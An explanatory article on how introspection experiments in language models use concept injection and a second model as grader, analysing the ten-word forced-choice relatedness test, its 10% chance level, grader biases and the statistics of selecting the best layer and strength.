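# Using a language model to grade free-text answers by forced choice: the ten-word relatedness test in interpretability experiments

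## Why these experiments need a grader

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. In one method, researchers choose a concept, such as bread or secrecy, plant it among a language model's internal numbers, and then ask the model what it is thinking about. Because they chose the concept, they know what a correct answer would be about. But the model answers in ordinary prose, so a grader, usually a second language model, has to decide whether the answer is correct.

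*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used this method to test whether Anthropic's Claude models can report on their own internal states. Anthropic first put the study online in October 2025, and other groups have since repeated and extended it on models whose internals anyone can inspect. In one of Lindsey's experiments, the second model read each answer next to a list of ten words, one of which was the planted concept, and picked the word most related to the answer. Scores from this ten-word test are easy to misread.

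### Planting a concept

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer changes these numbers, called activations, using information from the token and those before it. The experiments here work on the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers, and its residual stream holds 5,376 numbers for each token.

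A concept vector is a direction in those activations that stands for a concept. Lindsey made each one by subtraction. For secrecy, the model received the prompt "Tell me about secrecy." and Lindsey recorded its activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. Those numbers have something to do with secrecy. They also have to do with everything that such prompts share: the text is English, it makes a request, a reply comes next. So Lindsey ran the same prompt with 100 baseline words (desks, gondolas, vinegar and so on), averaged the activations, and took the average away:

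*v* = *h*(secrecy) − average *h*(baseline words)

Suppose a toy model had only three numbers per token. If the secrecy prompt gave (4, 1, 7) and the baseline average was (4, 2, 3), subtracting the average would give the concept vector (0, −1, 4). The first number would be 0 because it is the same for secrecy and the average word.

Injection means adding this vector to the activations of the tested model, the one under study, while it works on a different prompt that never mentions secrecy:

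*h* → *h* + α*v*

Here α is the strength of the injection. At strength 2, the toy model's activations would shift by (0, −2, 8). Injection predates the introspection experiments. Researchers had used it since about 2023, under the name activation steering, to push a model's output towards a topic or tone. This effect is also the working evidence that a vector stands for its word, since a strong enough injection makes the model's answers drift towards that word.

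The researcher has to choose a layer, a strength and a set of tokens for the injection. Lindsey tried layers throughout the model. Claude Opus 4.1 did best about two thirds of the way through its layers, at strengths of 2 and 4, but even there it reported an injected thought and named the concept in only about 20% of trials. It usually didn't report weaker injections, and stronger ones damaged its output. With "vegetables" injected, one answer read "fruits and vegetables are good for me", and at very high strengths the text was often garbled.

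Strengths do not carry over from one study to the next. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, added the raw vector and chose layer 37 and strength 4 for Gemma 3 27B. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, used a strength of 0.2 at the same layer of the same model. Because raw concept vectors in that model grow about twentyfold between layers 21 and 41, they first scaled each vector to the length of the activation it was added to. A strength of 0.2 therefore meant an addition one fifth as long as the activation.

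The tokens chosen for injection affect what an answer can show. In Lindsey's first experiment, the injection began just before the question and continued through the reply, so the vector was still influencing the output while the model wrote. In the experiment that used the ten-word test, the injection covered only an unrelated sentence in the prompt.

### Why the answer is free text

The tested model answers in free text because the experimenters want to know whether it can come up with the concept's name from the injected vector alone. Letting it choose from a menu of words would be simpler, but would put the name in the prompt.

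Free text also keeps information that multiple-choice answers would lose. Lindsey's first experiment counted a trial as a success only if the answer reported an injected thought before naming the concept or while naming it. One answer began by denying any injection, then used the word "amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injected thought. A model that answers this way may have inferred the injection from its own output, but on a multiple-choice form the trial would look like a success.

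Wrong answers can be informative too. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models. When Qwen3-235B reported an injection but named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. A multiple-choice test without "apple" as an option would have missed this pattern. They argued from it that the model can detect that something is off without having access to what it is, and falls back on a stock word.

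Free-text answers have to be graded. The simplest way is to search each one for the target word, which names the injected concept. When Lindsey injected "secrecy" into Opus 4.1, the model described a possible injected thought "perhaps related to concealment, hiddenness, or privacy". Most readers would say that the model had the right idea, but a search scores the answer as a miss because it doesn't contain the word "secrecy".

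More ordinary mismatches cause the same problem. Most of Lindsey's fifty concept words are plurals, and a search for "volcanoes" misses "volcano". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives an example in which the stored answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and the model has written "the FBI". A researcher can catch such cases with word stems and lists of synonyms, but would have to foresee that an answer about constellations might mention only Orion, and do the same for every other concept, of which Lederman and Mahowald used 821.

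A keyword search can also find the target word in an answer that should not get credit. In Lindsey's study, a model under an injection of "ocean" used the word while denying that it detected anything: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Outside introspection research, *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents that run experiments, similarly dropped a keyword search because it counted mentions of an explanation as diagnoses.

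Literal matching is still the better tool when only one string can be correct, and Lindsey used it to check whether models could copy a sentence word for word. It only detects whether a word occurs, but it does so exactly. In one experiment, Lederman and Mahowald counted mentions of the concept instead of correct answers. They went back to string matching for this because their model-based grader, which they had instructed to be very lenient, was sometimes too permissive.

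### A second model as grader

Grading the answers by hand would take a long time, though people would handle an answer like "concealment" well. Lederman and Mahowald injected each of their 821 concepts into Qwen at every combination of 15 layers and 5 strengths, for a total of 61,575 trials, and ran another 26,272 on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. A person who took ten seconds to grade each Qwen answer would need about 170 hours.

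The researchers use a grader, a separate language model that sorts each answer into a category. A program pastes the tested model's answer into a fixed prompt, sends the prompt to the grader, and records a short reply such as YES, NO or another single word. The result is the share of favourable replies. Lindsey used Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, and Lederman and Mahowald used Claude 3 Haiku. The grader works only from text, without access to the tested model's activations, and any mistakes it makes in reading that text affect the score.

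The practice of grading with a language model came from the evaluation of chatbots and other text generators. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) begins its short history with two works from 2023. Zheng and colleagues showed that capable models could judge other models' answers at scale, though with systematic biases, and G-Eval used GPT-4 to score text against written criteria. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, reviewed 3,334 conference papers on text generation and found that under 1% used model judges before 2023. In 2025, 46% used them and 43% used human evaluation. In October 2026, *Beyond fabrication* (2026) described such judges as standard in evaluation, and Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, note that they are also used in the social sciences.

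Researchers have adopted model judges faster than they have checked them. Only 16% of the 2025 papers counted by Yang and colleagues compared the judge with human raters. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, found a similar pattern in the narrower field of measuring uncertainty in generated text. Of 61 papers that automated the marking of answers as correct or incorrect, 14 had validated the method against people. The wide use of models as judges is therefore weak evidence that any particular grader works.

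### Three questions to put to a grader

The most direct question to give a grader is whether the answer names a particular concept, yes or no. For the prompt "What are you thinking about right now?", Lindsey's grader had to decide whether the answer described the AI as thinking about the target word "or something closely related to it". Merely mentioning the word did not count. For the prompt that explained the injection, the grader also had to check that the AI did not name the word before reporting an injected thought. Macar and colleagues kept most of that wording and added an instruction to reject answers that strong injection had reduced to repetition. Lederman and Mahowald had their grader sort the answers that claimed detection into correct, wrong and vague, which is how they found the apple answers.

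On the yes-or-no question, the grader would probably count concealment as closely related to secrecy and pass the secrecy answer. But "closely related" is imprecise, so two graders, or two versions of one grader, can draw the line in different places. The grader also receives the target word before the answer, which can influence how it interprets the answer.

A scale measures how closely the answer matches. Scales are common in research on steering, where the aim is to make a model write about something. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for steering methods, had a model rate from 0 to 2 how well a concept appeared in the output, with separate ratings for fluency and for relevance to the instruction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also uses a scale from 0 to 2, where 0 means the concept is absent, 1 means it is somewhat present but not obvious, and 2 means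 it is clearly there. Unlike a yes or no, such ratings can give partial credit to half-right answers, but to report how often a model identified the concept, someone must still decide whether a 1 is good enough. These scales also measure how much of the concept is in the text, regardless of how the text uses it. The answer about fruits and vegetables would presumably get full marks for "vegetables", though it doesn't report a thought.

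In the ten-word forced-choice test, the grader sees the answer and a list, and must reply with the listed word most related to the answer. It can't choose "none of these", and the list doesn't mark which word is the target and which nine are distractors. Judging relatedness is looser than deciding whether the answer names the concept. If the target is "secrecy", the answer only has to be more closely related to "secrecy" than to distractors such as "trumpets", "denim" and "volcanoes".

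With forced choice, the experimenter doesn't have to decide how close an answer must be to count as related, because the grader only judges whether it is closer to the target than to the nine distractors. Blind guessing would be right one time in ten, which gives a baseline for the result. The drawback is that the grader must pick one of the ten words even if the tested model refuses the question, produces garble or makes a vague remark about nature, and sometimes that word will be the target.

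## The ten-word test, step by step

Lindsey used the ten-word test in an experiment on whether a model can tell an injected concept apart from the text in its prompt. Each concept vector comes from a prompt that contains the concept's name, so injecting the vector for "bread" might make the model process its input as if the word were written there. In that case, a model that reported thinking about bread would only have misread its prompt. Lindsey therefore tested the model on two tasks under the same kind of injection: naming the word that comes to mind and copying a sentence. If the model mistakes the concept for text, it should copy the sentence less accurately.

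### From the prompt to the answer

Each trial pairs a random sentence from a list of fifty everyday ones with a random word from the fifty for which Lindsey had concept vectors. Suppose the draw gives "Fireflies flickered in the summer twilight." and "volcanoes".

The prompt begins "Tell me what word you think about when you read the line below", continues with "Answer immediately", and ends with the sentence on its own line. While the tested model processes this prompt, a program adds the volcano vector at one layer on the tokens of the sentence, but not on those of the instruction or the reply.

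The injection stops before the model writes its answer, so the concept can affect the answer only through attention, which lets a layer use information from earlier tokens. In the detection experiment, where the model has to say whether it notices an injected thought, the vector is still active during the reply. *Introspection or entropy?*, a replication of that experiment on 14 open models, attributes correct naming of the injected concept to this "concept leakage", which makes the concept's own tokens more probable. The ten-word experiment prevents this direct effect, but the model may still pick up the concept from the sentence's altered activations, as it would any other association with the sentence.

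The model samples its answer at temperature 1, which means it draws each token according to its computed probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The program stops the answer after five tokens. That is enough for "Volcanoes", but a model that starts with "When I read this line" will probably reach the limit before it names anything.

Removing "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models perform substantially worse, and Lindsey does not explain why. The token limit may be the reason, because without that instruction a model is more likely to open with a preamble, which is then all the grader receives. The instruction may also change what the model retrieves from the sentence. Raising the token limit would help distinguish between these explanations.

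### Copying the sentence

The second task is a separate run with the prompt "Repeat the line below", again followed by "Answer immediately" and the sentence. The injection again covers the sentence's tokens, and the model may write up to 15 tokens.

This task needs no grader. A program converts the sentence and the response to lower case and checks whether the response contains the sentence. The main text of the paper calls this an exact string match, but the check in the appendix ignores capitals and allows quotation marks or extra words around the sentence, provided everything fits into 15 tokens. Any change within the sentence makes the response fail. "Fireflies flickered in the warm summer twilight" would fail because of the added word "warm", which is what the experimenter wants if the volcano vector caused the addition.

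Copying might survive the injection because a vector added two thirds of the way through the model doesn't change the activations in earlier layers, where the wording of the sentence is still available. Lindsey suggests that the instruction to repeat the line may engage attention in early layers, while the question about thoughts engages it in later ones. Both kinds of information could also sit in the same layers, in different directions. Lindsey does not find it surprising that models hold both, given earlier evidence of abstract representations in middle and late layers. It is more notable that the model uses one kind when a request is phrased in terms of thoughts and the other when asked to copy.

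When Lindsey compares models, a sentence-word pair counts as a success only if the model passes both tasks. This joint score doesn't show which task the model failed. If a model named the concept in 30 of 50 pairs and copied the sentence in 40, its joint score could be anywhere from 20 to 30. Because the tasks are separate runs, no single answer shows the model reporting both the thought and the text.

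### What the grader receives

The grader, Claude Sonnet 4, is also one of the tested models. Its prompt opens with "Here is a word:" and the tested model's answer, then the question "Which word is it most related to out of the following list?" Ten words follow, one per line, and then the instruction "Answer in one word, without any punctuation."

The program draws the nine distractors at random from the 49 other words that have concept vectors. There are about two billion possible sets of nine, and each candidate appears in about 18% of lists. Since distractors and targets come from the same pool, the target doesn't stand out as a different sort of word.

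The program then converts the grader's reply to lower case and searches it for the target word. If the word is there, the trial counts as a hit.

Hiding the target from the grader is the best feature of the design. Even a lenient grader can't favour the right answer, whereas a lenient yes-or-no grader can pass almost anything. The prompt also leaves out the sentence that the tested model read, which is less helpful because the grader can't discount a word that the model would have produced from the sentence alone.

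Four of the fifty sentences contain a word from the concept list: lightning, snow, bread and memories. If the draw paired "Fresh bread was baking in the oven" with the bread vector, the answer "bread" would show nothing about the injection. Lindsey describes the injected word as unrelated to the sentence, but also describes drawing it at random and doesn't mention a filter. Only 4 of the 2,500 possible pairings share a word like this, so the chance of getting at least one in 50 draws is about 8%. Looser overlaps are more likely, such as waves crashing on a shoreline with "oceans", or twinkling stars with "constellations".

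The prompt offers no option for an answer that fits none of the words, but only the instruction forces a choice. If Sonnet 4 replied "None" anyway, the program would find no target word and record a miss. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, who ran injection experiments on models that also take images, instead used a judge that is given the target, treats singular and plural as the same, and can label an answer "unrelated".

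The prompt also simplifies by calling the answer "a word", when the grader may receive a phrase, the first half of a refusal, or a word cut off in the middle. Some of these can still be graded. Given "kaleidos", the grader would very likely choose "Kaleidoscopes", where a plain search for the full word would fail. But a grader told that "When I read this line" is a word has little basis for choosing. Lindsey's prompt for judging coherence in the detection experiment includes a warning that the response may be cut off at the end, but the ten-word prompt does not.

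In the detection experiment, an answer had to pass a separate coherence check before it could count as a success. Lindsey instructed the grader to reject answers with garbled or excessively repeated words, answers that didn't address the question, and answers in which the model denied having thoughts. The ten-word test has no such check, so all of these answers go straight to the relatedness question.

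### Four trials

The examples below show the effect of these choices. The answers and grader replies are invented, but the sentence about fireflies, the ten words and the scoring rule are Lindsey's. The words are Trumpets, Secrecy, Volcanoes, Satellites, Algorithms, Bags, Dynasties, Mirrors, Xylophones and Plastic.

| Tested model's answer | Grader's reply | Reply contains "volcanoes"? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
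| Volcanoes | Volcanoes | yes | hit |
| Warmth | Volcanoes | yes | hit |
| the the fl fl the | Plastic | no | miss |
| Volcano | Volcano | no | miss |

With the clean answer, the grader just has to match a word to itself. A string search would have given the same result, and the ten-word list only adds a chance of error.

"Warmth" is harder to interpret. "Volcanoes" is probably the most closely related of the ten words, so the grader followed its instructions in choosing it, and the trial counts as a hit. But a summer twilight could make a model answer "warmth" without any injection. The hit is therefore weak evidence that the volcano vector had any effect, yet it counts as much as the clean answer in the score. The hit also depends on the list. If "Deserts" had replaced "Bags", the grader might have chosen "Deserts" instead.

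The grader has to pick a word even though the garbled answer gives it no basis for choosing. Here it happened to pick "Plastic". If it had picked "Volcanoes", the program would have recorded a hit identical to the first one. Strong injections can also produce garble that repeats the concept, such as "vol volcan vol". The grader would presumably choose "Volcanoes" every time, and the trial would count as a success on this task, although the coherence check in the detection experiment would have rejected the answer. The joint score offers some protection, since a model in that state may well fail to copy the sentence.

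In the last trial, the program marks a correct answer as wrong. The tested model answered "Volcano", and the grader chose the right concept but replied in the singular, and "volcano" does not contain the string "volcanoes". This can happen with the 33 plurals among the 50 concept words. It can't happen with the other 17, such as "bread", because even a plural reply like "breads" contains the listed word. A grader that copies its choice from the list avoids the problem, and Sonnet 4 probably does so nearly always. When it doesn't, the error can only lower the score.

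Looking for the target anywhere in the reply can also raise the score. If the grader ignored the one-word limit and wrote "Mirrors or Volcanoes", the trial would be a hit if either word was the target. The concept words also include one pair, "phones" and "xylophones", in which the second contains the first. If "Phones" were the target and "Xylophones" a distractor, a grader that chose "Xylophones" would score a hit. Fewer than one list in 250 has this combination, so it hardly affects the results, but requiring the reply to equal the target, after removing punctuation, would avoid the error.

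### The published results

Lindsey ran the experiment on 50 random sentence-word pairs, at strengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and at layers spread roughly evenly through each model. The top strength is twice the maximum in the detection experiment's main sweep.

Lindsey plots the two tasks separately for Claude Opus 4.1. The model can both identify the injected concept and repeat the sentence when the injection is of intermediate strength and within a certain range of layers. The best layer is about two thirds of the way through the model, the same one as in the detection experiment. This agreement is mildly encouraging because the two experiments use different prompts, inject at different tokens and score the answers differently, so a quirk of the ten-word grader would not explain it.

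The comparison across models covers nine released Claude models, from Haiku 3 to Opus 4.1, and unreleased "helpful-only" variants trained to avoid refusals. Lindsey left out the helpful-only variants of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 because they didn't keep to the response format, according to a footnote in the web version of the paper. With a five-token cap and no coherence check, the grader would have received many answers from them that weren't words.

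Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best on the joint score, and every model in the comparison performed "well above chance levels". Lindsey plots the hit rates and describes them without giving percentages in the text.

These scores can't be compared with the roughly 20% that Opus 4.1 reached in the detection experiment, where it never reported noticing a thought when none had been injected. On the ten-word test, 20% would be only twice the 10% expected from guessing. The ten-word task is also easier, because the model only has to give a word when prompted and doesn't have to notice anything unusual. That may be why every model did well on it while most did poorly at detection.

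Each model's score in the comparison comes from its own best combination of layer and strength. With 50 pairs, one correct answer by chance adds two percentage points, so the highest of many noisy scores will tend to be somewhat too high. Lindsey calls the result only an "existence proof" of the ability and warns that it is probably sensitive to details of the prompt and the injection.

### What the paper leaves open

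Anyone rebuilding the test exactly would have to guess several details, most importantly the order of the ten words. The appendix describes the words as random, but this refers to which words are on the list, and Lindsey doesn't say whether the program shuffled them. If the target always came first, and the grader chose the first word whenever an answer made no sense, every garbled answer would count as a hit. With a shuffled list, about one in ten would.

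Lindsey also doesn't give the grader's temperature or say whether each answer went to the grader once or several times. It is unclear whether the program drew new distractors for every trial or reused the same lists across layers and strengths. If it reused them, unusually easy lists would raise the scores at every setting, and the sweep would not reveal this.

Public code doesn't settle these points. The paper doesn't mention any code of its own, and the replications with published code repeat a different experiment, the detection experiment. *Introspection or entropy?* extends an existing open-source implementation of it. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* tests two concepts on Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model and finds no successes in 400 injection trials. Its author supposes that Anthropic used in-house injection code and lists a small difference in code among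 the possible reasons for the null result. A replication of the ten-word test could likewise differ from the original in how it injects the concept, and also in how it builds the grader's list.

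## What the ten per cent chance level assumes

Lindsey's chance level of 10% clearly holds for a grader that picks at random from the ten words. But a language model doesn't choose at random when it receives a garbled answer. It may favour a particular word or position in the list, and graders do have such biases. The chance level can still be 10% despite them, but only as an average over many concepts, and only if the experimenter builds the lists in a certain way.

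### Why a biased grader still averages 10%

Suppose the tested model's answers carry no information about the injected concept. For each trial, a program draws a target from the pool of 50 words and nine distractors from the other 49, then shuffles the ten and sends them to the grader with the answer.

Take any list that the grader might receive, say one with volcanoes, mirrors, denim and seven other words. The program could have arrived at it in ten ways. It could have drawn volcanoes as the target and the rest as distractors, or mirrors as the target and the rest as distractors, and so on through the list. All ten draws have the same probability:

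P(this target and these nine distractors) = 1/50 × 1/C(49, 9)

Here C(49, 9) is the number of ways to choose nine words from 49. The value is the same whichever of the ten words is the target. Shuffling doesn't favour any of them, and the answer is assumed to be unrelated to the target. Given everything in the grader's prompt, each listed word therefore has a probability of exactly one in ten of being the target, so the grader will be right one time in ten however it chooses.

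Statisticians call the ten words exchangeable, meaning that the target could swap roles with any distractor without changing the probability of any given input to the grader. The order can be alphabetical instead of random, because a word's place then depends only on the spelling of the words and not on which one is the target.

The argument covers the tested model's habits as well as the grader's. If a model answered "apple" in every trial, the stock answer that Lederman and Mahowald found in Qwen, the grader might choose "Sugar" whenever it was on the list, but the average score would still be 10%. The same is true when the model takes its answer from the sentence. A model that answers "bread" to the sentence about baking gets an undeserved hit when the target is bread. But "Bread" is nine times as likely to be a distractor as the target, and when it is a distractor, the same answer produces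 a miss.

Statisticians have used this reasoning to turn human judgement into a valid test. *Statistical Inference for Exploratory Data Analysis and Model Diagnostics* introduced the lineup protocol, modelled on a police lineup, in which a viewer tries to pick the plot of the real data from among plots of simulated data. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) explains that if the real data are no different from the simulated data, a viewer who hasn't seen the real data before has a 1/*m* chance of picking the real plot from a lineup of *m* plots. The protocol works even though viewers may well find some shapes more eye-catching than others, because the real plot is no more likely than the rest to have the eye-catching shape.

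### A grader that loves oceans

The average obscures differences between words. If the answers again carry no information, a grader might still pick "Oceans" whenever it is on the list and otherwise guess at random.

When the target is oceans, the word is always on the list and the grader always scores a hit. For any other target, "Oceans" is among the nine distractors with probability 9/49, or about 18%, and the grader misses. In the remaining 40/49 of trials it guesses and is right one time in ten, which makes its hit rate 4/49, or about 8.2%. Oceans is the target in one trial in 50, so the overall hit rate is

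1/50 × 100% + 49/50 × 8.2% = 10%

The grader's bias still affects the scores by moving hits from 49 concepts to one. The tested model recognises nothing, but anyone who looked at the scores word by word would conclude that it recognises oceans perfectly and everything else slightly worse than chance.

The same problem can affect whole categories of words. Ten of Lindsey's 50 words name landscapes or weather: lightning, trees, avalanches, oceans, deserts, caverns, frosts, volcanoes, boulders and snow. Suppose the tested model always answers "nature", and the grader picks at random among whichever of these ten words are on the list, or from the whole list if there are none. About 92% of lists contain at least one. The hit rate would then be 46% for the ten nature words and 1% for the other forty, and the overall rate would again be 10%. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that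 models introspect better on nature than on manufactured objects.

Lindsey compared categories in the detection experiment and found that Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". That comparison used a yes-or-no grader, so this problem doesn't apply to it. Making the same comparison with the ten-word test would require a separate chance level for each concept or category, measured with control runs.

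### When the chance level moves

The argument fails if targets and distractors come from different pools. If the targets are abstract nouns and the distractors are household objects, a refusal such as "I don't have thoughts" will probably make the grader pick the one abstract word on the list, which is always the target. The chance level for refusals could then approach 100%, or be close to zero if the grader tends to pick objects instead.

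The tested concepts and the distractors can also come from different pools by accident. A researcher short of time might test only five concepts but draw the distractors from all 50. If oceans is one of the five, the grader that favours oceans scores 27% on answers that contain no information. Or a researcher might run a pilot, keep the concepts that scored best, and continue to draw distractors from the full list. With the "nature" answers, the ten nature words would be kept, and the chance level for the main experiment would be 46%. Drawing the distractors from those ten words too would bring it back to 10%.

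Rejecting pairs in which the target appears in the sentence is a sensible precaution, but it can shift the chance level. If the sentence about baking contains the word "bread", that word can never be its target, though it can still be a distractor. A model that answers "bread" would then score about 8.2% on this sentence if the grader guesses whenever "bread" is not on the list, so the error works against the tested model. Removing the sentence's words from the possible distractors as well would correct it.

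The order of the list matters because a grader may pick some positions more often than others. Suppose it picks the last word in 18% of trials, whatever the words are. Shuffling the list keeps the chance level at 10%, but always putting the target last raises it to 18%. In 50 trials, ten or more hits would occur about 41% of the time at a chance level of 18%, but only about 2.5% of the time at 10%.

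Replies that break the format also change the chance level. Under Lindsey's scoring rule, chance is the average number of listed words in a reply, divided by ten. If the grader writes "None" in a fifth of trials and a single listed word in the rest, chance is 8%. If it names two listed words in every reply, chance is 20%.

An experiment without a grader shows how much this can matter. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) added a vector at one of ten labelled tokens and asked the model to give the label or answer "none", which counted as wrong. With random vectors in place of concept vectors, Qwen3-4B found the right token in 0.84% of trials and Llama 3.1 8B in 6.71%. Gemma 3 12B never found it. The researchers describe these results as below chance.

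But Qwen named a token in only 3.37% of those trials, and Llama in 24.9%. If the labels had been uninformative, a tenth of them would have been right, so the chance level was about 0.34% for Qwen and 2.5% for Llama. Both models scored more than twice their chance level. Random vectors therefore seem to have left some trace of their location in these two models, which is hidden when the scores are compared with 10%.

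### How far luck can go in 50 trials

A chance level of 10% means five hits in 50 trials on average, and any single run will differ from this. The number of hits follows the binomial distribution, the same distribution that describes the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin:

P(*k* hits) = C(50, *k*) × 0.1^*k* × 0.9^(50−*k*)

By pure chance, ten or more hits occur about 2.5% of the time, and nine or more occur 5.8% of the time. With the usual 5% threshold, a result therefore needs at least ten hits, or 20%, to count as evidence against pure chance.

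This holds for one setting that the experimenter chose beforehand. Lindsey instead reported each model's best combination of layer and strength. The paper doesn't give the number of layers, but ten layers at five strengths would make 50 settings. If the settings were independent and the answers uninformative at all of them, the probability that at least one setting reached ten hits would be

1 − (1 − 0.0245)^50 ≈ 71%

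The best of the 50 would average just over ten hits, so a search through settings that have no effect will typically produce a reported score of about 20%, twice the nominal chance level.

| Hits in 50 trials | Hit rate | Probability at one setting | Probability for the best of 50 settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 18% | 5.8% | 95% |
| 10 or more | 20% | 2.5% | 71% |
| 11 or more | 22% | 0.9% | 37% |
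| 12 or more | 24% | 0.3% | 15% |
| 13 or more | 26% | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 14 or more | 28% | 0.03% | 1.4% |
| 15 or more | 30% | 0.007% | 0.4% |

Where Lindsey's plots have error bars, they show the standard error of the mean, which is 5.7 percentage points for ten hits in 50. A result of 20% therefore looks clearly above the 10% line. But the error bars show only the noise at one setting and aren't adjusted for the search that found that setting. With so few trials, they aren't very accurate even for a single setting. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual normal approximation for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

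The figure of 71% is probably too high for a real experiment, because the settings aren't independent. Two neighbouring layers at the same strength will often produce the same answer, so 50 settings offer fewer than 50 separate chances of a lucky result. However the settings are related, the probability that at least one of them reaches a given score is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For 14 hits, that limit is 50 × 0.03%, or about 1.4%.

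The threshold rises slowly as the search grows. Doubling the search from 50 settings to 100 raises it from 13 hits to 14. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, study the same problem in research that compares the layers of two networks and reports the best-matching pair. They show that the expected maximum of *M* unrelated comparisons exceeds the mean by at most a multiple of √(log *M*). They also note that deeper networks have more pairs to compare, so their maximum scores tend to be higher. Introspection experiments would have the same problem if they tried more layers in larger models.

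Picking the best of several settings also inflates the measured size of real effects. If ten settings all had a true hit rate of 40% and each was tested on 50 trials, the highest observed hit rate would be about 50%.

### Searching without fooling oneself

Researchers have a good reason to search over injection layers. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected vectors into one of nine numbered sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B, an open model, which sentence they had altered. At the same strength, the model was right in 37.7% of trials when they injected at layer 6 and 89.6% at layer 0. An experimenter who fixed the layer in advance could have badly underestimated the model's ability.

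The error is using the same trials to choose the setting and to score it. Statisticians call this circular analysis or "double dipping", and *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* includes it. It is still common in this field. For example, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compares six models by each model's peak accuracy at its best layer and strength, next to a line that marks chance for a single setting.

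The simplest remedy is to choose the setting with one set of concepts and measure the hit rate with another. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength for each model using 1,000 common words, then tested that setting on other concepts and tokens. Accuracy on the new trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, was still between 44% and 66%, so a lucky choice of setting can't explain the result. But these scores overstate how well the models would do with an arbitrary concept, because Zou and colleagues also kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best during calibration.

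For the ten-word test, an experimenter could divide the 50 words into two halves of 25, choose the setting with one half, and draw both the targets and the distractors of the final test from the other. Taking the distractors from the same half as the targets keeps the chance level at 10%. Because the final test would use only one setting, it would avoid the 71% problem and could be larger than the search. With 500 independent trials, a hit rate of about 12.5% would be enough to rule out chance at the 5% level.

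Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, shows how much the best of many scores can shrink when it is measured again on data not used to select it. Robbani searched 1,089 locations inside Mistral-7B for the one whose representation of demographic groups best matched the differences between those groups in surveys. For groups defined by race and religion, the best location had a correlation of 0.45 with the survey data. When Robbani chose the location with one part of the data and scored it with another, the correlation fell to between 0.21 and 0.32. For age and political party, it fell only from 0.74 to about 0.6.

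Using each half once for choosing and once for testing makes better use of the data but complicates the error bars. Rubin and colleagues chose settings on two random seeds and scored them on the third, in all three combinations. They warn against treating the three scores as independent experiments, since each seed also helped to choose the settings tested on the others.

If new trials are too expensive, the experimenter can keep the best score and compare it with the best scores that chance would produce. The ten-word test makes this unusually cheap. The grader never knew which word was the target, so its replies would have been the same if another word on the list had had that role. A program can therefore pick a new "target" at random from each list, score the existing replies against these false targets at every setting, and record the best hit rate. Repeating this *B* times gives the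 distribution of the maximum, and the p-value follows from a formula in *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting test questions in training data:

p = (1 + number of relabelled runs whose best score is at least the real one) / (1 + *B*)

If none of 999 relabelled runs matches the real best score, p is 0.001. If the experiment used the same lists at every setting, the false targets must also be the same at every setting. The simulation then reproduces the similarity between neighbouring layers, which a simple correction can't account for. *Multiple testing* (2026) gives a worked example with ten related tests, in which this approach finds two significant results and multiplying each p-value by ten finds none.

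Relabelling corrects only for selection. If the target was always last on the list, the false targets would be spread over all ten places, so the simulation would wrongly count a preference for last place as a real effect.

### Repeated words and sentences

Fifty random draws from 50 words produce about 32 different words, so some concepts come up two or three times. These repeats don't distort the comparison with chance, provided the program draws the word, the sentence and the distractors afresh for each trial. If the answers carry no information, each trial then has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, even if the grader tends to pick words related to oceans.

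Chance scores vary more when trials share a target and a list. Suppose an experimenter tests ten concepts five times each and always shows the grader the same ten words for a given concept. If the model's answers are garbled and the grader always picks the same word from a given list, each concept produces either five hits or five misses. The expected score is still 10%, but the 50 trials contain no more information than ten, so scores of 20% or 30% become quite ordinary.

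The same situation arises in lineup studies when several viewers judge one set of plots. *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015) adjusts the binomial distribution for the dependence within a lineup. In *Statistical significance calculations for scenarios in visual inference*, VanderPlas, Röttger and colleagues replace the binomial with a model in which some plots are more likely to be chosen than others.

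Survey researchers summarise the loss of information with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to repeated answers:

design effect = 1 + ρ(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the average number of trials per concept, and ρ is the correlation between trials of the same concept. With five trials per concept and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, so 50 trials give about as much information as 17 independent ones.

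Repetition also matters when there is a real effect. If the bread vector is easy for a model and the denim vector is hard, two trials with bread reveal less about concepts in general than one with each. Sentences can differ in the same way. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends standard errors that account for groups of related questions, and finds that on real tests they can be more than three times as large as the naive ones. For the ten-word test, it would be simplest to use many concepts once each. If that isn't possible, the experimenter can average the trials for each concept and treat each average as one observation.

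### Is "well above chance" far enough above it?

In Lindsey's comparison across models, the copying task can only lower the joint score, so the chance level is at most 10% if the lists were in random order. A model that copies 80% of the sentences would score about 8% by luck, so the comparison with 10% is slightly too strict in this respect.

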